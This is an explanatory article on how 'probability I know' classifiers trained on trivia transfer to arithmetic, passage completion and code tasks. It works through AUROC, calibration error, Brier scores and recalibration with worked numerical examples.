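# How trivia-trained "probability I know" classifiers transfer to arithmetic, code and reading tasks

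## How a model is trained to predict whether it knows the answer

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a language model's estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly, made before it writes any answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned language models to predict P(IK) for trivia questions, then tested them on arithmetic, passage completion, Python programming and mathematical word problems. The experiments help show whether a model can learn something general about the limits of its own ability, or only which trivia questions it tends to get wrong.

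On arithmetic, code and reading tasks, a classifier trained only on trivia still tended to give higher scores to questions the model could answer than to questions it could not, though how strongly depended on the task. But the scores were often badly wrong as probabilities, and usually too low. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) later found that in open models, simple classifiers trained on trivia transferred to other factual questions but transferred poorly to mathematical reasoning.

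A classifier can stop ranking questions correctly or stop giving accurate probabilities, and these failures matter to different users. Someone who wants to send the hardest tenth of a batch of questions to a human expert needs only a correct ranking, while someone who wants the model to decline whenever its chance of success is below one half needs accurate probabilities.

### From thirty answers to one number

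Training starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training as a chat assistant. Kadavath and colleagues used models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They took questions from *TriviaQA* (2017), by Joshi, Choi and colleagues, a dataset with 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts. They chose it for its size because the classifier needs a lot of training data.

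For each question, the model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1, which means it drew each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, without sharpening them towards the most likely ones. The same question could therefore get several different answers. Each question came after ten other trivia questions, picked at random, with their answers. A string comparison against the reference answer decided whether each sample was correct, and this "10-shot prompt" was there to keep the model's answers in a format suited to that comparison.

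The fraction of the 30 samples that are correct is called the question's ground-truth P(IK), although it is an estimate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "expected accuracy" and gives the variance of an estimate from k samples as μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the true success rate, meaning the rate over unlimited samples. With k = 30 and μ = 2/3, the standard deviation is about 0.09, so a question with 20 correct answers out of 30 could easily have a true rate anywhere between 0.5 and 0.83. Yang and colleagues took 100 samples per question to steady the estimate, but small samples remain in use. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, computes P(IK) from 20.

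A model can also have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer in the ordinary sense. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite (non-prime) integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so its ground-truth P(IK) would be about 0.75 even if it didn't know what "composite" means. Guessing rarely works that well on TriviaQA questions, but "knows" in these experiments always means "usually gets right when sampled".

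The next step turns the 30 graded samples into training data. Each sample yields one copy of the question, with the label "I know" if the answer was correct and "I don't know" if it was not. Take a question with 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. The training set then holds 20 copies with the first label and 10 with the second, and the classifier has to give all 30 the same prediction p, because the text is identical. Training lowers the cross-entropy, a loss that charges −ln p for every "I know" copy and −ln(1 − p) for every "I don't know" copy:

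L(p) = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function, −20/p + 10/(1 − p), is zero at p = 2/3. The average loss over the 30 copies is 0.64 at that value, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.84 at an overconfident 0.9. Thirty yes-or-no labels therefore have the same effect as a single fractional label, which is why Kadavath and colleagues describe the copying as a convenience.

In general, cross-entropy is lowest on average only when the predictions equal the true probabilities, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). This is a reason to hope for good probabilities on trivia, but not on other tasks, because a loss computed on trivia questions doesn't determine what the predicted probability should be for a multiplication problem.

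The prediction comes from a value head, a small extra output that Kadavath and colleagues added to the network alongside the outputs that predict the next token. It produces one number, z, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability; a prediction of 2/3 corresponds to z = 0.69. The head produces a score at every token, so one can see how the score changes during a question. However, the training loss was applied only at the last token of the input, and the test scores are also taken there. At that point the network has processed the ten examples and the whole question but has not generated anything.

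Training then adjusted the whole model along with the new head. The learning rate was a third of the one used in pretraining, and each update used a batch of 7,680 labelled copies, the number that 256 questions supply. Kadavath and colleagues found that an unusually large batch was important because the labels are so noisy. The question in the example above, for instance, comes with the "wrong" label a third of the time. This method differs from a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Because fine-tuning on trivia can reshape those activations to suit trivia, the two methods may well transfer differently.

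Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model without a value head, by having it respond to the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They thought a few worked examples from an unfamiliar task, placed in the prompt, might help the model adjust its percentages to that task. They saw no major gain in early experiments, so they continued with the value head but recommended revisiting the idea.

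Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) took a similar approach in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after answering an arithmetic question, and found that the percentages stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of question. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to state their confidence before they start thinking. They reward the models for coming close to the share of correct attempts at the same problem, which is the same quantity as ground-truth P(IK).

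Without such training, the accuracy of the percentages a model states in words depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues asked three open models for their chance of answering correctly, and compared the stated percentages with probes trained separately for each dataset. For gpt-oss-20b, the percentages had a smaller squared error than the probe on five of seven datasets. For Qwen3-8B, they had a larger error than the probe on all seven, and on three they did worse than random numbers between 0 and 1. The 2022 decision to drop the method looks reasonable for the models of the time, but it doesn't show that the method fails for other models.

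### Measuring the ranking and the probabilities

Discrimination is how well the scores rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones, whatever the size of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known questions above a cut-off against the share of unknown questions above it, as the cut-off moves. There is an easier way to think about the area, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a proof that it is equivalent: AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known question scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. With ties counted as half,

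AUROC = P(known > unknown) + ½ P(known = unknown)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a classifier scores four questions, of which the model knows two:

| Question | Score | Half the score | Does the model know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | no |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | no |

There are four pairs of one known and one unknown question. A scores higher than B and D, and C scores higher than D but lower than B, so the AUROC is 3/4. The column of halved scores gives the same AUROC because halving doesn't change the order.

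Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of success. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should turn out correct. To check this on real data, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions, cut them into ten bins of equal size, and plot for each bin the average prediction x against the observed frequency y. A well-calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal, and points above it mean that the classifier is underconfident. The calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal over the N bins:

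E = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|

With just two bins of 100 questions each, suppose the average predictions are 0.3 and 0.7 while the model gets 50 and 80 questions right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and the calibration error is 0.15. (Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width instead and weight each by the number of predictions in it, so figures from different papers need not match.)

A classifier can have a low calibration error without indicating which answers will be wrong. Finlay and colleagues point out that a classifier can look well calibrated if it predicts the task's base rate, the share of questions that the model answers correctly, for every question. Such a classifier has an AUROC of 0.5.

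The Brier score responds to both kinds of failure. It is the mean squared gap between the prediction p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower average squared gap is better. For the four questions above, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.185. With the halved scores, the average is 0.259, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every question. The halved scores still rank three of the four pairs correctly, while the constant prediction ranks none. A classifier can therefore be useful for sorting questions even when its probabilities are less accurate than a constant guess.

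This happens with real systems as well as toy ones. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated partway through a chain of reasoning whether it would end in a correct answer. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, one version of their tracker improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a moving average of the same kind of signal, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best simple baseline.

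Brier scores are also hard to compare across tasks. *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives the score for always predicting the base rate q as q(1 − q). That score is 0.25 when the model answers half the questions correctly but 0.09 when it answers only one in ten correctly, although the prediction doesn't distinguish between questions in either case. A low Brier score on a very hard task may therefore show little more than that the classifier gives low probabilities on that task.

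### What counts as a known question

AUROC needs every question to be either known or unknown, and ground-truth P(IK) is a fraction. Kadavath and colleagues split it at 0.5. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are correct, which with 30 samples means at least 16. Their Brier scores for P(IK) use the same split labels. (For the word problems, where few questions pass that mark, some of their charts use 0.25 instead.)

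The split throws information away. A question with 16 correct answers gets the same label as one with 30, and the opposite label from one with 15. Near the boundary, the label is close to random. If the true success rate is exactly one half, 30 samples produce the label "known" about 43% of the time. No classifier can rank such questions reliably, so even an ideal one would usually score below an AUROC of 1.

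The split label also makes the Brier score harsher than the training target. For the earlier question with a true success rate of 2/3, a classifier that predicts exactly 2/3 has a squared error of zero against the true rate. Against the split label, which for this question will nearly always be 1, the error is (1/3)², or 0.11. Some evaluations instead compare the prediction with the correctness of a single sampled answer, which gives an average error of 0.22. Yang and colleagues prove that the first and third errors always differ by the variance of correctness across the model's sampled answers, which no classifier can remove. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only when they are measured against the same quantity.

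On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. The AUROC means that in about 86 of every 100 random pairs of one known and one unknown question, the classifier scored the known question higher. A constant prediction could match the Brier score only if the model knew more than 81% of the questions or fewer than 19%. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the split labels just described. Kadavath and colleagues call the larger classifiers very well calibrated on trivia, and their charts show higher calibration error for the smallest. The method works on trivia, so any failure on other tasks is a failure of transfer.

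### The tasks and the two classifiers

The transfer tests use four kinds of question, all of them out-of-distribution for a classifier that has only seen trivia:

- Mixed arithmetic is a computer-generated set of sums, differences, products and short combinations of these, such as "What is 7,781 minus 5,071?"
- LAMBADA, from *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), by Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, asks for the last word of a story passage that people can guess after reading the whole passage but not from its final sentence alone.
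- Python function synthesis gives the model the start of a real file from the code-sharing site GitHub, ending in a function's name and description, and counts an attempt as correct if the finished function passes its tests.
- GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, consists of grade-school mathematical word problems, which the model solves in writing before a grader checks the final number.

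These tasks differ from trivia in format as well as subject. Arithmetic uses the same layout as the trivia prompts, with ten solved examples followed by a short question. LAMBADA and GSM8K prompts also include ten examples, but the LAMBADA questions contain whole passages and the GSM8K examples include worked reasoning. The Python tasks have no solved examples, and the classifier's input is code with no question. A drop in performance on Python could therefore come from the unfamiliar layout, the unfamiliar skill, or both, and the 2022 experiments do not separate these causes.

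Kadavath and colleagues compare two classifiers on these tasks. One received P(IK) training only on TriviaQA, and the other on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. The four-task classifier did no worse on trivia than the trivia-only one, with an AUROC of 0.873 and a Brier score of 0.145. On arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, it shows what the same method can achieve with training on the task, so the gap between the two classifiers' scores measures how far the trivia-only one falls short. Neither classifier trained on GSM8K, so the comparison there is between transfer from trivia alone and transfer from a mixture that includes some arithmetic.

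## From trivia to arithmetic

On arithmetic problems, the trivia-only classifier was better at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't than it was on trivia, but its probabilities were less accurate. Arithmetic is therefore the clearest case of a classifier that keeps its discrimination on a new task but loses its calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues wrote a program to generate the problems, which they call Mixed-Arithmetic. The set has 19 types of problem, defined by the operation and the number of digits:

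| Operation | Digits in each number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 to 5 | 95,837 plus 27,060 |
| Subtraction | 1 to 5 | 13 minus 88 |
| Multiplication | 1 to 3 | 423 times 740 |
| Sum of several numbers | 1 to 3 | 38 + 82 + 43 + 19 + 45 |
| Mixed operations | 1 to 3 | 622 * 363 - 596 |

The easiest problems are like "What is 4 plus 9?", and most people would need a pencil and a minute or two to solve the hardest. The model had to answer without writing out its working.

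For the 52-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia-only | Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Trivia-only | Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| Four-task | Arithmetic | 0.987 | 0.042 |

The trivia-only classifier put about 7 in 100 pairs of known and unknown problems in the wrong order, and the four-task classifier about 1 in 100. The transferred ranking was good, but training on the task improved it.

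The gap in Brier score is much wider. Always predicting the base rate would match the score of 0.194 if the model knew about 74% or 26% of the problems, and would beat it if the base rate were closer to 0% or 100%. Kadavath and colleagues describe the trivia-only classifiers as mostly underconfident on new tasks.

### How a good ranking can come with bad probabilities

Suppose a model knows four of eight problems. The classifier gives each known problem a score of 0.4 and each unknown problem a score of 0.1. All 16 pairs of one known and one unknown problem are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. The squared gap is 0.36 for each known problem and 0.01 for each unknown one, which gives

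Brier = (4 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.01)/8 = 0.185

A user who let the model answer only when the score was above 0.5 would get no answers, although the scores perfectly separate the problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the user relabels 0.4 as 1 and 0.1 as 0, the Brier score falls to 0 and the AUROC stays at 1.

The four trivia questions in the previous section's table also had a Brier score of 0.185, but their AUROC was only 0.75 because an unknown question (B, at 0.6) scored higher than a known one (C, at 0.4). Relabelling can't bring that Brier score down to 0 without swapping B and C. The lowest score it can reach while respecting the order is 0.125, by giving A a 1, D a 0, and both B and C 0.5. So relabelling can fully correct only one of the two sets, even though both start with the same Brier score.

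### What recalibration repairs, and what it needs

The relabelling is a simple case of recalibration, which replaces every score s with h(s) for some function h. The natural choice for h(s) is the share of questions with score s that the model knows. If the model knows 70% of the arithmetic problems that score 0.3, then 0.3 becomes 0.7. The new scores are calibrated by construction, and the questions keep their order as long as h is strictly increasing.

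For the same reason it can't improve the order. Take a known question a and an unknown question b. If h is strictly increasing, then

s(a) > s(b) exactly when h(s(a)) > h(s(b))

Adjusting scores with a strictly increasing function keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof and concludes that a score with poor discrimination needs replacing, because adjusting it afterwards won't help. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) splits probability estimation into two steps, first finding the best ranking and then finding the increasing function that turns it into probabilities. On arithmetic, the trivia-only classifier's ranking was fairly good, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

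There is a small exception when a function gives two different scores the same value, because AUROC counts a tie as half. Giving B and C the same value of 0.5 raises the AUROC on the four trivia questions from 0.75 to 0.875, although the new scores contain no information about which of the two the model knows. Isotonic regression, a common method that fits the best non-decreasing step function, creates such ties. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the method turns the ROC curve into its convex hull, which limits the gain. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that methods using additional features can change the ranking, so they can do better than a correction based on the score alone. For arithmetic, that might mean a separate correction for each operation.

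To fit h, one needs arithmetic problems on which someone has already sampled and graded the model's answers. These should be separate from the data that trained the classifier, according to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the guide to recalibration in a widely used machine-learning library. The guide describes two main options. The sigmoid method, also called Platt scaling, fits only two numbers, A and B, in

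p = 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B))

Platt scaling works best with small samples or with an underconfident classifier whose errors are similar at high and low scores. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it needs more than about 1,000 examples to avoid fitting noise. Labels are easier to get for arithmetic than for tasks that need a human grader, because a program can write the problems and check the answers.

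The labels must also come from the right task. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that Platt scaling fitted on held-out examples also works on new data from the same distribution, but this doesn't show that it works on data from a different one. Fitting the correction on trivia would change almost nothing, since the larger classifiers were already well calibrated there. Fitting it on arithmetic and applying it to everything would raise the trivia scores, which were already right. If a score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of success on trivia but a higher chance on arithmetic, no single function of the score can correct both, so the user has to know which kind of question each score is for.

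Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did find a single correction that worked across tasks for another set of probabilities. They tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that its probabilities on questions with fixed answer options were badly calibrated. Softening them all with the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. A shared fix of this kind can't work for P(IK), because its scores are well calibrated on trivia but underconfident on other tasks.

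### Could the length of the numbers explain the ranking?

The arithmetic problems differ so much in difficulty that rating those with longer numbers as harder might be enough to rank them well. The AUROC of 0.928 therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model learned from trivia to recognise the limits of its own ability and applied this self-knowledge to arithmetic.

Published results for OpenAI's GPT-3 show how strong this cue can be. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the largest model answered 2,000 random problems of each type after seeing solved examples:

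| Digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

These accuracies imply that ranking an equal mix of the eight problem types by digit count alone, shortest first, would give an AUROC of about 0.92, almost the same as the trivia-only classifier's 0.928. The comparison is rough because GPT-3 is a different model, the mix leaves out the other operations, and the calculation counts single answers as right or wrong, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used the majority of 30. Digit count would also do worse if multiplication were included, since GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit products right. But the operation is as easy to see in the question as the digit count, so a rule that used both could recover much of the loss.

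A formula from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why the overall AUROC can't settle the matter. Bulut's groups are repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem, but the formula applies equally to problems of the same type:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(within groups) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between groups)

Here λ is the fraction of known–unknown pairs in which both members come from the same group. A score that depends only on the group gives every member the same value, so its AUROC within groups is exactly 0.5. In the GPT-3 example, with problems grouped by digit count, λ is only about 0.10. The other 90% of pairs compare problems of different lengths, and digit count orders 96.6% of those correctly:

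0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.966 ≈ 0.92

A rule can therefore score above 0.9 without distinguishing any two problems of the same length. Bulut found a real case of this when reconstructing a published method that uses the early part of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be correct. The method's AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem.

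Kadavath and colleagues report only one AUROC for P(IK) across the whole arithmetic set, and none within a single type of problem, such as three-digit multiplication. Without that test, the claim that the trivia-only classifier relied on number length is an inference from the test's design, and nobody has shown that it did. It is also unclear how trivia would teach such a rule. One possibility is that long numbers resemble obscure names, because any particular one is rare in the model's training text.

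Some evidence from other models counts against the simple rule. Lin and colleagues tested the rule directly on GPT-3, which they had trained to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers. They compared it with a predictor that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format, and was trained on the same addition and subtraction problems. On multiplication and division, the predictor's mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.127 for GPT-3. On questions with several correct answers, the two were nearly level, at 0.297 and 0.290. GPT-3 had evidently learned more than these features, at least for multiplication and division. But it was trained on arithmetic, and its training labels were average accuracies for whole types of problem, so training did not directly reward it for distinguishing between problems of the same type.

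In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested error detectors on a single type of problem. They took 800 three-digit additions, half of which Google's small Gemma 2 2B model answered correctly, and read the model's activations just before it answered. Some of the detectors decode two digits from the activations, the first digit the model is about to write and the first digit of the correct sum, and predict an error when the two differ. Most of the detectors predicted whether the model would get that digit right with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the additions were all three-digit, this suggests that a model can contain information about its coming errors beyond the length of the numbers. But these detectors were trained on the same kind of addition, and a classifier trained on trivia might not find that information.

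A comparison with a length-only baseline would have helped too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) included one for probes trained to predict success on mathematics problems. Question length alone gave AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.73, and the linear probes beat it in eight of nine settings. But those problems were mostly written in words, and the length of a word problem is a weaker guide to its difficulty than the number of digits in a multiplication.

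### Larger models transfer better

Kadavath and colleagues also trained classifiers on trivia alone, using their models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. AUROC generally rose with model size on arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA. Calibration on these new tasks also tended to improve with size, but remained very poor on LAMBADA. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that larger classifiers generalise better.

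On arithmetic, the trend is hard to interpret because each classifier predicts the success of its own model, and the models differ greatly in skill, with the smaller ones getting almost every problem wrong. GPT-3 showed the same pattern: its 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and every other type less than 10% of the time. A small model's AUROC therefore depends on the few problems that count as known, probably the shortest ones, while the largest model's depends on a broad mix. Some of the rise could come from this difference, but the AUROC also rises on two quite different tasks, which makes it less likely to be the whole explanation.

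Model size mattered less in a later test on open models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia that reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than most of those for smaller models.

Repeating the 2022 test on newer models would require harder problems. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. With so few wrong answers, an AUROC is unreliable, and with none it is undefined. Longer multiplications would work better. Ideally, the test would use many of the same length, so that number length couldn't help the classifier, and the model would get about half of them right.

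## From trivia to completing a passage

On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the missing last word of a story passage, the trivia-only classifier did badly at both ranking and calibration, whereas on arithmetic it did badly only at calibration. Longer texts didn't always cause problems for P(IK), though. Its scores rose on average when Kadavath and colleagues put a relevant Wikipedia article before trivia questions.

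In LAMBADA, the reading task in the 2022 tests, the reader has to work out the last word of a story passage rather than answer a question about it. Paperno and colleagues took passages of about 75 words from unpublished novels, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the last word from the whole passage, and ten others failed to guess it from the last sentence alone, with three tries each. About one candidate in 25 met these conditions.

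Kadavath and colleagues turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank question and put ten solved ones before it. With an invented passage, the end of the prompt looks like this:

> Question: Please complete the following passage by filling in the blank:
> Nora had left her violin on the train. She rang the lost property office twice that week, and on Friday a clerk rang back. "Good news," he said. "Somebody has handed in your ____."
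> Answer:

The last sentence alone would allow an umbrella or a phone, but the first sentence points to a violin. The solved examples show that the answer should be exactly one word, which a language model could not otherwise infer, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With such examples, GPT-3 completed 86.4% of the passages correctly, about the same as the human accuracy of 86% cited in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019).

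### Low scores and a weak ranking

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia-only | Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Trivia-only | LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 |
| Four-task | LAMBADA | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The trivia-only classifier did worse on LAMBADA than on any other task, by both measures. It put about 39 in 100 pairs of known and unknown passages in the wrong order, compared with 50 for guessing and about 15 for the four-task classifier. The passages therefore contain plenty of information about whether the model will succeed, but the classifier didn't learn to use most of it from trivia.

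The Brier score is far worse than the 0.25 that a classifier would earn by always predicting 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues put the poor calibration down to uniformly low scores, and a simple example shows how much damage these can do. Suppose the model can complete 75% of the passages and the classifier gives every passage a score of 0.25. The gap is then 0.75 for each known passage and 0.25 for each unknown one:

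Brier = 0.75 × 0.75² + 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.4375

This is close to the real figure of 0.431, but the 75% is only an illustration, and other combinations fit about as well. For example, if the model could complete 86% of the passages, a constant score of 0.30 would give 0.434.

For any constant score s and base rate q, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier = q(1 − q) + (q − s)²

In the example, the two parts are 0.1875 and 0.25. Raising every score from 0.25 to 0.75 removes the second part and more than halves the total. But the AUROC stays at 0.5, because the scores are still all equal.

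The real scores varied a little, and in roughly the right direction, since the AUROC was above 0.5. Correcting their level with a strictly increasing adjustment wouldn't improve the ranking, because the scores would stay in the same order. Suppose the model can complete 75 of a user's 100 passages, and the user sends the 25 with the lowest scores to a person. Choosing 25 at random would catch about six of the passages the model can't complete. If the scores for passages the model can and can't complete follow bell curves of equal width, choosing by scores with an AUROC of 0.606 would catch about nine, and choosing by the four-task classifier's scores, with an AUROC of 0.853, would catch about 16.

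Adjusting a classifier's cut-off can help more when its scores still rank examples well on the new task. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates questions a passage answers from questions it doesn't. The direction carried over between datasets, especially after a slight adjustment to the cut-off. On LAMBADA, however, no cut-off could help the trivia-only classifier much.

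The lack of passages in the training data may be part of the reason. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a probe to predict whether a passage answers a question. Both were trained on the same answerable questions with their passages. One was also trained on unanswerable questions with their original passages, which were often on the right subject, and the other on unanswerable questions with no passage. Even after the same calibration, the version trained without passages for the unanswerable questions ranked new questions worse, with AUROCs of 0.923 against 0.947 for one model and 0.904 against 0.934 for another. Those losses are small, but the trivia-only classifier was trained on no passages at all. The comparison is loose because these probes predict what a passage contains, while P(IK)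 predicts whether the model will succeed.

### Adding an article to a trivia question

TriviaQA supplies Wikipedia articles with its questions, so Kadavath and colleagues could score each question twice, once alone and once after its article. They cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% when the question appeared alone to 78% when it followed an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

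The average score across TriviaQA questions also rose, and it rose more with shorter articles. Kadavath and colleagues presume that this is because the relevant fact is easier to find in a short article. They describe the classifier as trained only on bare questions, which fits the trivia-only classifier better than the four-task one, which was also trained on LAMBADA passages.

The score should rise if the article makes the model more likely to answer correctly. But the paper doesn't report how often the model answered correctly with the articles, so the experiment tests only the direction of the change, not its size. For the Idaho question, even 78% may be too low, because the article's first sentence contains both the state and the year. The classifier could have been underconfident here, as it was on LAMBADA.

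Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did measure accuracy in a similar experiment. They trained a probe on Llama-2-7B to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Adding the supporting text to TriviaQA questions raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut the entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although its training data included no questions with supporting text. The articles in the 2022 experiment therefore probably helped the model a great deal too. The result is weaker evidence about P(IK) itself, because the probe predicts disagreement between answers instead of correctness, and in this test it used the model's activations from after the answer.

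The 2022 experiment also did not include an irrelevant article as a control, although Kadavath and colleagues did try irrelevant hints on word problems. It is therefore hard to rule out that any extra text would have raised the score. This concern is reasonable because *NOVA* (2026) reports that models state higher confidence when irrelevant passages accompany the correct one.

Relevant text can also make a model overconfident when it lacks the answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured models' confidence before answering as the probability of choosing to answer instead of asking for more information. Some of their questions have three steps, each with its own Wikipedia paragraph and each depending on the answer to the one before. When the prompt contained the paragraphs for the first two steps but not the last, the untrained model's confidence was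 0.71 and its success rate was 0.06. The prompt always held three paragraphs, with unhelpful ones as padding, so the amount of text can't explain the high confidence. Training on many combinations of paragraphs lowered the confidence to 0.16. A P(IK) classifier that reacted the same way would give a high score to an article on the right subject that lacked the answer, and the 2022 experiment wouldn't have revealed this error.

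The effect of article length is some evidence against the idea that extra text is enough to raise scores, since longer articles should then have raised them more. But questions with short articles may differ in other ways. Obscure subjects tend to have short articles, and questions about them probably start with low scores that have more room to rise.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues includes the missing control. They wrote short factual scenarios and added either a sentence with the answer or an irrelevant one, keeping the prompts equally long. They trained probes only to distinguish prompts with the answer sentence from prompts with no added sentence. Within each scenario, these probes still ranked the answer sentence above the irrelevant one almost perfectly. But their cut-offs transferred badly, so accuracy averaged across the two classes was 0.64 for one model and 0.59 for the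 other, where guessing gives 0.5. Resetting the cut-offs raised these to 0.90 and 0.92. So a probe can learn to respond to the answer without having seen irrelevant text in training. However, the words alone were enough to tell the two kinds of added sentence apart, so the probes may not have needed information about their meaning.

### Why an article may help more than a story

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The article experiment compares the same question with and without help, while the LAMBADA ranking compares different passages. Li and colleagues show that the squared error of a set of confidence scores splits into the error in each problem's average score and the error in how the score changes with the evidence for that problem. A classifier can therefore react well to new evidence and still be wrong about which problems are hard.

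The 2022 experiments don't explain why the scores on LAMBADA were so low, so the three explanations below are hypotheses.

The first is the question format. LAMBADA prompts have the same "Question" and "Answer" labels as trivia prompts, but they contain a story with a gap in it. Adding an article to a trivia prompt leaves the question unchanged. The article may also repeat words from the question, as the Idaho article does with "rodeo", "hall of fame", "established" and "2013", and a classifier could treat this overlap as a sign that the answer is nearby. A LAMBADA prompt has no actual question for the passage to overlap with. One could test whether this matters by asking ordinary questions about the same stories, such as "What had somebody handed in?", and checking whether the classifier's scores rise by more than the model's accuracy does.

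The kind of answer may matter too. Trivia answers are often the names of well-known people and places. In LAMBADA, 48% of the missing words are proper nouns, mostly the names of characters in novels that few people have read, and 37% are common nouns. If the classifier learned from trivia that unfamiliar names make a question hard, it would give low scores to passages with missing names. But the model doesn't need to know these names already, because Paperno and colleagues found that every missing proper noun also appears earlier in its passage. A simple way to test for this effect would be to compare the scores for missing names and missing common nouns.

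The third explanation is that trivia depends on recalling facts, while LAMBADA depends on inference. An article supplies a fact that the model would otherwise have to remember, and the classifier may have learned to detect whether a fact is available from either memory or the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues suggest something similar when they take the result as a sign that how models store long-term memory is connected to how they use information in the prompt. A LAMBADA passage usually has no single fact to look up, even when it already contains the missing word. The model has to infer which character is speaking, or what someone at breakfast is likely to miss.

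*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) provides some evidence that a model could have one of these abilities without the other. In five open models, probes trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but they scored answerable questions almost the same whether the model got them right or wrong. By analogy, an article might raise P(IK) because it makes an answer available, whereas every LAMBADA passage already has an answer that people could find, and only the model's success varies. The analogy is imperfect because Wagner's unanswerable questions have no accepted answer at all, and their wording alone was enough to separate them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Also, unlike Wagner's probes, the trivia-only classifier learned from whether the model's answers were correct.

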